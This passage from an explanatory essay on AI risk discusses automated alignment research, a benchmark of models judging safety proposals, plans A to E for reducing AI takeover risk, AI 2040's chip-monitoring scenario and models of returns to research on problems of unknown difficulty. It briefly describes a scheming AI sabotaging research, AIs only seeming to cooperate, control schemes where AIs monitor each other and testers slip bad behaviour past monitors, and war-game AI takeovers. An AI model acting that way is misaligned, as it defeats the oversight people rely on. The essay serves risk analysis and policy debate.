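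The agents also tended to use the same ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer one answer over another. If a popular approach stopped working on more capable models, hundreds of apparently separate attempts would fail for the same reason.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could go wrong when AI does research that is hard to check. A scheming AI could sabotage the work. People and AI could also fail to find a solution but recognize this, and could then still decide not to build the next system. The paper focuses on a worse possibility that requires no malice, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers then go ahead with a misaligned system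 because they believe it is safe. More automated research of this kind could make developers more confident without making the system safer.

### Can AI judge safety research?

Catching such errors requires the ability to judge research that no test can score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this ability in AI models by asking them which of two safety research proposals is better.

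Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months' and four years' experience, rated them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers rated the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person supported the same choice an estimated 77 percent of the time.

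The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs it would usually score between 40 and 60, so Fable 5 was only just above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

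Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting.

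The test may underestimate people as well as models. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, so if the researchers share a mistaken idea of what will make AI safe, a model that learned to agree with them would repeat their mistake.

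The researchers' disagreements also matter for humanity's best effort, because people have to decide which projects to fund long before they know which will work. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched each other's only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. After discussion, the judgements they were strongly confident in matched 68 percent of the time. Some of the initial disagreement came from misreading the proposals, but the researchers also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work.

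## How large do researchers think the AI risk would remain under a best effort?

A few researchers have tried to estimate how much risk a best effort would leave. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent if the world tries very hard and at 75 percent if it hardly tries. Researchers are unlikely to agree on such estimates because they disagree about which techniques will work.

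### Five levels of effort

Greenblatt describes five plans, each assuming a different level of political will and therefore a different amount of time for safety work. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety for about ten years and let AI become more capable only slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work.

Plan C depends on a single company, which is two to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses that lead to reduce misalignment. It then hands further work over to its AIs, quickly and perhaps in a makeshift way. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a plan of this kind requires a responsible leading company whose managers will accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months.

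In Plan D, the company's leaders take little interest, and a small team of employees does what it can with limited compute. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten employees, if they were really thoughtful, could substantially reduce the risk from their company. But if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some will very likely be careless. In Plan E, almost nobody works on the problem, so the main task is to create the political will for one of the other plans.

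Moving from Plan E to Plan A would cut the summed hazard from 1.39 to 0.07, or to about a nineteenth. The remaining risk of 7 percent would still be seven times the 1 percent used earlier as an example of an accepted level.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much more detailed picture of a strong response, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and the US and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the United States makes only good choices in it, while other countries act as the team thinks they really would. The scenario is therefore close to a best effort by one country.

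The group also labels its alternatives with letters, but their meanings differ somewhat from Greenblatt's. Plan D is a race at full speed. In Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months and stays ahead of China. In Plan B, it also hinders China's progress, possibly through sabotage. Plan S shuts AI development down.

Plan A starts with tracking AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced ones, so the two governments can control where new chips go. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips. Under the plan, they halt AI development for about six months in 2029 while they set up the monitoring.

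After that, companies train new models only in data centres that publish their research activity, including the training methods, but keep conversations with customers private. Because everyone can see how the leading models work, other companies and countries catch up, and no single company or government gets an army of AIs that nobody else can match. The two governments raise the permitted level of capability in steps, then stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as good as the best human experts. Society changes very fast even with this slowdown. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

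Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, explains the alignment work in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies first rely on control, in which AIs from several companies watch each other and testers keep trying to get bad behaviour past the monitors. Researchers then change the training, look inside the models and try again, until they have expert-level AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has been able to test. These AIs do the rest of the research, looking for methods that would still work on a superintelligence.

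Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish this in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. If they couldn't, the governments could extend the pause.

Money is a minor obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that the system would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could start without the equipment by sending inspectors to check that the chips are switched off, although the idle chips would produce no revenue.

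### How the plan could still fail

Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carry out Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for his own Plan A. To keep the total at 15 percent over ten years, the world's risk would have to average about 0.14 percent a month, far below the 1 percent a month that the same group has suggested as a cap for each company.

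The group thinks the most likely failure is that regilators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. Kokotajlo worries most about the early years, when regulators and scientists have the least practice. He says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, expect the plan to go wrong at about this stage, before anyone has expert-level AIs that are really trying to help. In that case, the huge AI workforce would never become available, or would only seem to cooperate. Kokotajlo thinks a method robust enough for superintelligence probably exists, but he accepts that there may be none.

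The second most likely failure is that the agreement breaks down, for instance because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. If the two countries stopped showing each other their research, each would suspect the other of racing, and both would probably start racing.

The group has tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but a few still ended in disaster. In one, the governments severely restricted compute but couldn't see how the remaining compute was being used. Alignment research made little progress for several years. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

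These games are better evidence about politics than about alignment. Whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned, so we can't learn from the results how often real AIs would be. The players in the Plan A games also didn't have to bring about the first agreement, which may be the hardest step. Ten games are also too few to estimate the risk precisely, since two failures in ten would fit a true risk of 15 percent about as well as one of 30 percent.

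### Slowing down or stopping

Some researchers would rather stop AI development altogether. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four possible futures and favours one called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. This strategy seems to depend on the fewest conditions. Regulators would also approve no new models, so they couldn't approve a dangerous one by mistake, which the AI Futures Project considers Plan A's most likely failure.

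Alexander argues that a plan that moves too slowly could also fail. Arms control treaties rarely last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government could also secretly build a dangerous AI with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors never found, an effort the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade. As chips and methods improve, people may eventually be able to train such an AI on equipment small enough to hide almost anywhere.

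A ten-year slowdown faces the same dangers as a halt, but the AI Futures Project expects it to produce useful progress in that time. A halt is better only if the agreement lasts, or if people can use the years to prepare without help from stronger AIs. Kokotajlo accepts this and says he would consider recommending Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could remain stable for decades.

Commenters on the group's announcement propose other versions. One argues that control over data centres will fail once somebody publishes a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter would therefore forbid researchers to share new findings, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's openness. Kokotajlo replies that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous the systems are. Another would let research on better methods continue but severely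 restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### A faster race after a broken deal

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres while the agreement holds back improvements in AI methods. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this could make a broken agreement far more dangerous. By his figures, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI research run f times as fast, a race that would have taken time T at the start of the agreement takes

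$$T' = \frac{T}{f^{\,n}}$$

where n is the number of tenfold increases since then, two by 2033 and four by 2040. Davidson uses a value of 5 for f, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project. A race from automated AI research to superintelligence that would have lasted a year then lasts about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo himself guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. At that rate, the same race would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Davidson's point still holds after this correction, because nobody could do much new safety research in either period.

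The AI Futures Project says the new data centres must be easy to destroy. Each side would have switches that disable the other's new chips. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada, so that either country could seize its rival's machines without a large war. If the agreement collapsed, the world would return to roughly the compute it had at the start, but with several more years of alignment research. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a broken agreement would leave people no worse off than if they had never made one.

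That depends on somebody destroying the chips. In the scenario, AIs would do most of the work by the mid-2030s, and Kokotajlo says the whole economy would crash if each side destroyed the other's data centres. A government might hesitate to start this destruction during a crisis, or wait until its rival had gained a lead. Destroying chips also wouldn't make researchers forget any better methods they had found in the meantime.

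### Surviving by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that the world has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover with far less effort than this, even if the groups working on the problem gain no more people or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. He doesn't want anyone to relax, because he thinks a real chance of survival is not good enough.

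To avoid catastrophe, the world would have to be lucky twice. The first AIs with roughly human abilities would have to be safe enough after fairly simple training and testing, as in Anthropic's optimistic scenario. Developers would then have to use those AIs for safety research and computer security early enough to deal with stronger systems, including ones from careless companies. Assuming a 50 percent chance of each, the chance of both would be 25 percent.

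Greenblatt also gives a 25 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan E, where almost nobody tries to prevent one, so he and Karnofsky may not disagree much. Karnofsky's main disagreement is with people who think the world has almost no chance on its present course, such as Yudkowsky and Soares. The commenter who wants to ban the sharing of research is also in this group, and puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of control at 98 percent if the leading companies continue roughly as they have.

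Karnofsky also prefers a collection of separate measures to a single plan. He favours measures that help even if they only partly succeed, and help more the better they go, even if people neglect everything else. Plan A is riskier in this respect because its parts depend on one another. If inspectors can't find the chips, a government learns little from published research about what its rival is doing. If nobody can destroy the new data centres, building them makes a later race faster.

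### The chance that nobody carries out the plan

The 15 percent applies only to worlds where governments carry out Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's authors give a 5 to 20 percent chance that this or something like it happens. The host of the Lawfare interview says that after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the estimated chance of Plan A rose from 15 to 18 percent, while that of Plan D, a full-speed race, fell from 30 to 20 percent.

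The law of total probability combines the two kinds of estimate. If q is the chance of Plan A, the total risk is

$$P = q \times r_A + (1 - q) \times r_W$$

where r_A is the risk under Plan A and r_W is the average risk under whatever happens instead. The table below uses Kokotajlo's 15 percent for r_A and two assumed values for r_W. The higher one fits his view that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

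| Chance of Plan A | Total risk if r_W is 30% (assumed) | Total risk if r_W is 60% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.3% | 57.8% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

With a 20 percent chance of Plan A and an r_W of 60 percent, 48 of the 51 percentage points of total risk come from worlds where no one carries it out. Making Plan A perfectly safe would lower the total by only three points, while raising its chance from 20 to 30 percent would lower it by 4.5. Whether the best effort leaves a risk of 7 or 15 percent therefore makes little difference to the risk people face today, but it matters a great deal to whether that effort would be enough.

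The 4.5 points are based on the assumption that Plan A causes the whole difference between 15 and 60 percent, but some of it may have other causes. Governments that can negotiate and enforce such an agreement are probably more competent in general, and would handle AI better than average even without it. If their risk without the plan would have been 40 percent, the plan lowers it by 25 points, not 45. The comparison could instead understate the plan's effect if a frightening incident led governments to adopt it and also showed that AI was harder to align than people had thought. The same caution applies to Greenblatt's 7 and 75 percent, which also describe different worlds rather than the same world with and without an effort.

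### Guesses about different things

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and describes p(doom), the usual name for such estimates, as shorthand for a best guess. Guesses that assume a particular plan are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to check them if humanity died out, and even if it survives, nobody will find out what would have happened under a different plan.

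The estimates don't all cover the same outcomes either. Greenblatt's are for AI takeover. His 7 percent therefore excludes a case that Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" could well include, where a perfectly obedient AI helps its owner become a permanent dictator. In one of the war games, people solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. In another interview, Kokotajlo gave a 70 percent chance that things go horribly wrong. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about AI for businesses, warns readers not to take this as the probability of extinction.

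Forecasts about AI can also change quickly. When Kokotajlo's team began writing its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, his median date for the automation of AI research was 2027. It was 2028 by publication, 2030 in late 2025, and about 2028 again by August 2026. In *AI 2040*, governments reach their agreement in 2029, which would be too late to prevent this automation if his median date is right. Partly for this reason, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it.

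Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind the percentages. Inspectors could try to locate a known set of chips and count how many they miss. Testers can measure how often an AI gets forbidden actions past its monitors, and engineers can build the monitoring devices. If inspectors found only 90 percent of the chips, a secret project could have more than six times as many chips as the AI Futures Project expects, and Plan A would have to finish sooner.

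Surveys include many more people, but they usually leave out how humanity responds to the risk. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The questions didn't specify how hard the world would try to prevent this, so a researcher who answered 5 percent might have thought that alignment was easy, or hard but governments would act in time. Asking the same researchers to estimate the risk under a race, a short slowdown and a ten-year agreement would help show which of these they believed.

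## How much does extra work help when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Estimates of the AI risk differ partly because nobody knows how much work alignment needs. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but a charity can estimate the cost fairly well. Developing fusion power or aligning superintelligence might take, in total, twice the work people have done so far or a thousand times as much. In a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to reason about such problems.

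### A formula for ignorance

The essay assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the total amount of work needed to solve it, and that any less work solves none of it. This assumption suits problems such as a research question or a campaign for a new law, which people have to solve only once and can't easily compare with earlier tasks. Splitting the problem into parts may not help anyone estimate D, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

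If people don't know even the order of magnitude of D, they can start by spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Let a be the least work that could plausibly solve the problem and b the most. The chance that a total of M is enough is the share of the scale from a to b that lies below M:

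$$P(D \le M) = \frac{\ln(M/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose people have done an amount of work R without success. That rules out every difficulty up to R and leaves only the stretch from R to b. The chance of success by M is the share of this stretch that the new work covers:

$$P(\text{success by } M) = \frac{\ln(M/R)}{\ln(b/R)}$$

The lower limit a has dropped out, so people don't have to agree on it.

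Hardly anyone's beliefs would stop abruptly at b, but in the essay's example, the even spread differs from a smoother curve by little more than a factor of two over the central range. The even spread fits badly if people know a lot about one end of the scale. For example, they may have a slow method that is certain to work, which makes a difficulty near the amount of work that method requires much more likely than the formula implies.

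### A thirtyfold effort

Suppose that b is 1,000 times R, so the problem needs at most a thousand times the work done so far.

| Total work | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.01 × R | 0.14% |
| 2 × R | 10% |
| 10 × R | 33% |
| 30 × R | 49% |
| 100 × R | 67% |

If humanity's best effort would raise the total work done thirtyfold, it has about a 51 percent chance of falling short. The chance of catastrophe could be lower, because people may have other defences, such as deciding not to build a superintelligence they can't align.

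Every doubling adds the same 10 percentage points but takes twice as much work as the one before. As estimated today, a unit of work that brings the total to 30 × R therefore adds only a thirtieth as much as a unit done now.

The best effort's chance of success depends on the upper limit, b, which is a guess. Raising b from 100 × R to 10,000 × R lowers the thirtyfold effort's chance of success from 74 percent to 37 percent. The value of a doubling falls by fewer percentage points, from 15 to 7.5.

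Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which puts no upper limit on difficulty and has a long tail of very hard cases. If we choose its one parameter so that the next 1 percent of work is worth about the same as in the table, a thirtyfold effort fails 61 percent of the time and a thousandfold effort fails 37 percent of the time. So two people can agree about the value of the next project and still disagree about whether the best effort is likely to be enough.

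### When there may be no solution

Both versions assume that enough work would eventually succeed. If there is a chance u that the problem has no solution, the chance of success is multiplied by 1 − u. With u at 20 percent, the thirtyfold effort has a 39 percent chance of success. Of the 61 percent chance that it falls short, 20 points come from cases where the problem has no solution and 41 from cases where more work would have solved it.

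Failure should make people more pessimistic about whether a solution exists. Let F be the chance that the work would have succeeded by now if there were a solution. By Bayes' rule, the new chance that there is none is

$$u' = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-F)}$$

Ten times the work has a one-third chance (F) of solving the problem if it can be solved, so failure raises the probability that it is impossible (u) from 20 to 27 percent. That probability reaches 33 percent after thirty times the work without success and 71 percent after five hundred times. Even a long run of failure is therefore weak evidence of impossibility if people thought from the start that the problem might need a thousand times as much work.

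Under the formula, the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 8 percent at the start to 13 percent after the thirtyfold effort has failed, even though that failure gives people more reason to think the problem is insoluble. The chance rises because b stays fixed while the work gets closer to it. After failing for that long, people would probably raise b as well, and the next doubling might then seem no more likely to succeed than the first.

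### One problem or a whole field

The smooth curve for a single problem describes what people should expect beforehand. They actually see a long period without a solution and then, perhaps, a solution. In a field with many separate problems, progress itself may grow logarithmically.

Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about one unit of work, ten that take 10 units and ten that take 100. The first group takes 10 units in total, the second 100 and the third 1,000, so each tenfold increase in work produces roughly the same number of new solutions. Cotton-Barratt finds that this pattern holds approximately whether researchers choose the problems with the most benefit per unit of work, start with the easiest, or work on all of them at once. In a simulation of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, researchers who divided their work equally solved 58 with 1,000 units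 and 81 with 2,000. Doubling the work reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the value would have halved if solutions had grown logarithmically.

The derivation holds only if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are only weakly related to the value of solving them. It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment may be such a case, since a single fault that nobody has thought to test for could determine whether people keep control of AI. The single-problem model would then be the better guide, even if the field as a whole is making good progress.

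Most of the evidence for logarithmic returns in fields comes from cases where progress stayed steady while budgets grew rapidly. If resources grow by a constant percentage each year and returns are logarithmic, progress should be the same every year. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt points out that the United States has also approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially rising spending. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which fits the same law if companies learn by producing.

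This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on rough measures. A count of new drugs leaves out how useful they are, and causes other than a shortage of easy discoveries may have slowed approvals. Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to the square root in young ones. Under a square-root law, thirty times the work gives about 5.5 times the progress. If young fields such as AI safety follow this law, extra work loses its value more slowly than a logarithmic law implies.

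Returns may also depend on what a funder is buying. The forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the cost-effectiveness of projects follows a power law, the value of the next dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. Logarithmic returns correspond to an η of 1, so doubling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. With an η of 0.375, which Open Philanthropy has used for one charity evaluator's grants, doubling the budget cuts that value by only 23 percent. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still prefers a logarithmic model for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but thinks a power law could suit research funding, since there may be endless mediocre work to pay for.

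### Solving it sooner, or in time

If people would have solved a problem eventually, extra work mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of this for a problem whose funding grows steadily. An extra dollar today advances the solution by one dollar's share of that later year's spending, provided other funders don't change their plans. If A is current annual spending, B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, and p is the chance of success before total work reaches b, the expected benefit of the dollar is roughly

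$$\frac{B}{A} \times \frac{p}{\ln(b/R)}$$

In an illustrative estimate for fusion, each dollar spent brings about $22 of benefit. The estimate is based on annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total work has increased a hundredfold.

For a state risk, the benefit of finding a solution a year earlier is the hazard it removes during that year. If a better defence would remove a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, having it a year earlier lowers the cumulative risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

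This way of counting fails when a solution is useful only if it comes by a certain date. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message. An alignment method found after an AI takeover would likewise be too late. With a fixed deadline, only the total work done by then matters.

If no other work is coming, an extra 1 percent of R today adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success, as in the table. If others will have raised the total to 30 × R by the deadline, it adds only about 0.005 points. Raising everyone's work by 1 percent all the way to the deadline would still add 0.14 points.

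Extra time could help much more. If total work grows by half each year, delaying the deadline by a year adds about 6 points. This is one way to make sense of Amodei's belief that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, though it assumes that the work keeps growing during the delay.

The deadline for AI is also uncertain, so finishing sooner helps. If there is a 10 percent chance that the deadline falls in a particular year, having a solution by the start of that year instead of the end lowers the chance of being too late by 10 percentage points.

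### The trouble with one best guess

Planners often replace this uncertainty with a single estimate of how much work a problem needs. In the worked example, half the probability lies below about 31.6 × R, so that is a natural best guess. The formula gives a 30-fold effort a 49 percent chance of success and a 32-fold effort a 50 percent chance, but a planner who took the estimate literally would conclude that the first is certain to fail and the second is certain to succeed.

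A group that could supply the last 2 × R of work might therefore believe that the whole outcome depended on it, even though its help would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point. A group that could only double today's work would see no point in trying, although doubling the work has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem.

The average difficulty is an even worse guide. A few very hard cases raise it to about 145 × R, but there is a 50% chance that the problem needs less than 32 × R.

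### How much tractability varies

Funders often compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easily extra work makes progress). In the formula for solving a problem sooner, importance corresponds to B, neglectedness to 1/A and tractability to p/ln(b/R). Cotton-Barratt notes that if a problem might be soluble and might turn out to be easy, the logarithm limits how much tractability can vary.

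Thomas Kwa extends this argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). His baseline is a problem with a 10 percent chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to have a 10 percent chance of being solved. Kwa thinks people would do better than that on most problems that have a solution, and gives starting a Mars colony as an example. One more doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few important problems that easy remain unsolved. Most problems worth considering therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, whereas the scale 80,000 Hours uses covers a ten-thousandfold range.

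The even spread on a logarithmic scale leads to a similar conclusion. For a doubling to have only a 1 percent chance of success on a soluble problem, b would have to be about 10^30 times R. If b is 1,000 times R, the chance of success is that low only if there is a 90 percent chance that the problem has no solution. Calling a problem extremely intractable is therefore usually a strong claim about whether it can be solved at all.

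Kwa makes exceptions for problems that can't be solved even in theory, problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. Teleportation may be impossible even in theory, and certainly nobody has a plan for achieving it. Clearing a pile of rubbish has roughly linear returns, because each extra worker hauls away about as much as the last. A commenter on the post cites Rob Bensinger as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to approach the core problem of AI risk. Someone who agrees can accept Kwa's argument in general but still expect another doubling of alignment research to achieve almost nothing.

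Other commenters discuss a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. One thinks the student probably has more than a 1 percent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, even if it looks very hard, because they might find a trick. Another replies that the chance could easily be lower if the student has tried every tool they know and can't learn new ones. The more hopeful view is more plausible for a research field than for an isolated student, because a field can usually develop new tools.

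### When small efforts achieve nothing

Some work has no effect below a minimum scale. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. As a comment on Kwa's post points out, going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Early money could still help by attracting more, but in this case large sums were obviously coming anyway.

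Politics has similar thresholds. A campaign for a new law may persuade 40 percent of a parliament and change nothing, while the last few votes needed for a majority decide whether the law passes. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi criticises the assumption that returns always diminish and that the best opportunities are the easy ones, arguing that it fits large institutional changes poorly. Research can also have rising returns at first, as people learn, specialise and share equipment. Caspar Oesterheld makes this point in a passage quoted under *A cause can be too neglected*.

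When progress requires a minimum amount of spending, small contributions lose much more of their value than a best effort does. If the worked example required a test facility costing 5 × R before any further progress could be made, doubling the work would achieve nothing, because the added money would not be enough to finish the facility. A thirtyfold effort could pay for the facility and still have a 47 percent chance of success, compared with 49 percent without the extra cost.

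The forum essay *concave and convex altruism* describes the unfinished stage as a valley where extra money has no impact. Donors then need to coordinate, because if ten donors each choose a different one of ten such projects, all ten may fail for lack of money, even though the donors could have completed one together. They may also do better to choose the project that would achieve the most once fully funded, rather than the one that makes the best use of the next dollar.

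A threshold is less of a problem for small donors when nobody knows where it is. An early comment on the essay notes that uncertainty about the cost of such projects brings back diminishing returns in expectation. Each contribution has some chance of being the one that reaches the threshold. The valley is a problem for a donor only if people know roughly how wide it is, as they did with the vaccine.

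### What researchers learn by failing

The analysis so far assumes that researchers learn from failure only that the difficulty is greater than R, or that there may be no solution. In practice, they can often tell more. For example, nobody should expect another $100 to produce a working fusion plant today, because the remaining engineering work is obvious.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which a solver can spend resources to find new approaches and divides a fixed amount of effort among those found so far. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. A valid approach succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. If an approach hasn't worked yet, the solver can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

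If the solver knew how hard the problem was, the best policy would be to give each approach the same amount of work and never return to an abandoned one. When the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes going back to abandoned approaches. In one of Wu's examples, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, three quarters of approaches are valid, and a valid approach works twice as fast if the problem is easy. The best policy is then to try the first approach until time 1.06 and the second until 2.12, then work on both until 2.25 before starting a third.

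Failure on the second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a hard problem would explain why a valid first approach had not succeeded yet. Under the example's assumptions, while the solver works on the second approach, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 60 to 69 percent, and the chance that the first approach is valid rises slightly, from 41 to 43 percent. Researchers who return to an old idea may therefore be responding sensibly to what they have learned since.

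If a hard problem is merely slow, Wu's solver never stops looking for new approaches. If hard means impossible, the solver eventually does stop. The evidence for impossibility then depends on how many different approaches have failed. Let u again be the initial chance that the problem is impossible, and v the chance that any given approach would work if it isn't. After N approaches have each failed despite almost unlimited work, the chance of impossibility is

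$$u' = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-v)^N}$$

If a problem has a 20 percent chance of being impossible, and each approach to a solvable problem independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, then exhausting one approach without success raises the chance of impossibility to 33 percent. Exhausting three raises it to 67 percent, and five to 89 percent. Further work on the first approach alone could not raise it above 33 percent.

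This affects how people should count attempts. If every method that Chen and colleagues' AI agents tried against sycophancy had failed, that would have been strong evidence against the idea nearly all the methods shared, but weak evidence that nothing could work.

Researchers may also try too few approaches because of how funders pay them. Wu models an entrepreneur who does the work of thinking of new approaches but shares the reward for success with an investor. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur stays with each approach too long and starts new ones too rarely. If the difficulty is known, the investor's best contract offers a larger share for early success, to encourage a broad search at the start. If both may become more pessimistic about the difficulty, raising the share later can be better because it keeps the entrepreneur exploring.

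## How is the marginal impact of research and policy work estimated?

A logarithmic curve describes how returns diminish, but a funder choosing between a telescope, a network of clinics and a treaty campaign also needs to know how much each would lower the risk. Most published estimates multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that the work would remove, though at least one of these numbers is usually a guess. They then compare the result with the cost of the work.

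### Asteroids

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what it would cost to save a year of human life by defending the Earth against asteroids. The defence costs $20 billion and halves a chance of about one in a million that an asteroid ends humanity this century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time, extinction would cost 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. The cost per life-year in dollars is then

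$$\frac{20 \times 10^{9}}{10^{-6} \times 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 10^{16}} = 2.50$$

This result depends largely on the assumed size of the future population. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, with perhaps 40 years left each, raises the cost to $125,000 per life-year.

The estimated cost per life-year also depends on the chance of extinction. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) estimates a 1 in 1.5 million chance per century of an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide. It assumes that such an impact has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and that early detection has a 5 percent chance of preventing the damage. Both percentages are deliberately low placeholders. Using these figures in Matheny's formula would raise the cost from $2.50 to about $3,750 per life-year.

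Newberry also estimates what the asteroid surveys have achieved for people alive now. The surveys cost about $600 million. Before they began, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit this century was about 1 in 5,000, and such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. If detection has a 5 percent chance of averting those deaths, the surveys saved 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each.

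That is an average over all the work done so far, and the next project would achieve less. The surveys found nothing on course to hit, so the chance of an undiscovered impact has fallen to about 1 in 120,000. Finding the remaining large asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion, which Newberry calculates as $75,000 per life. But this second calculation leaves out the 5 percent. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, almost 50 times the average for the earlier surveys. The search might still be worthwhile, since US government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, but the average isn't enough to determine that.

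### Engineered pandemics

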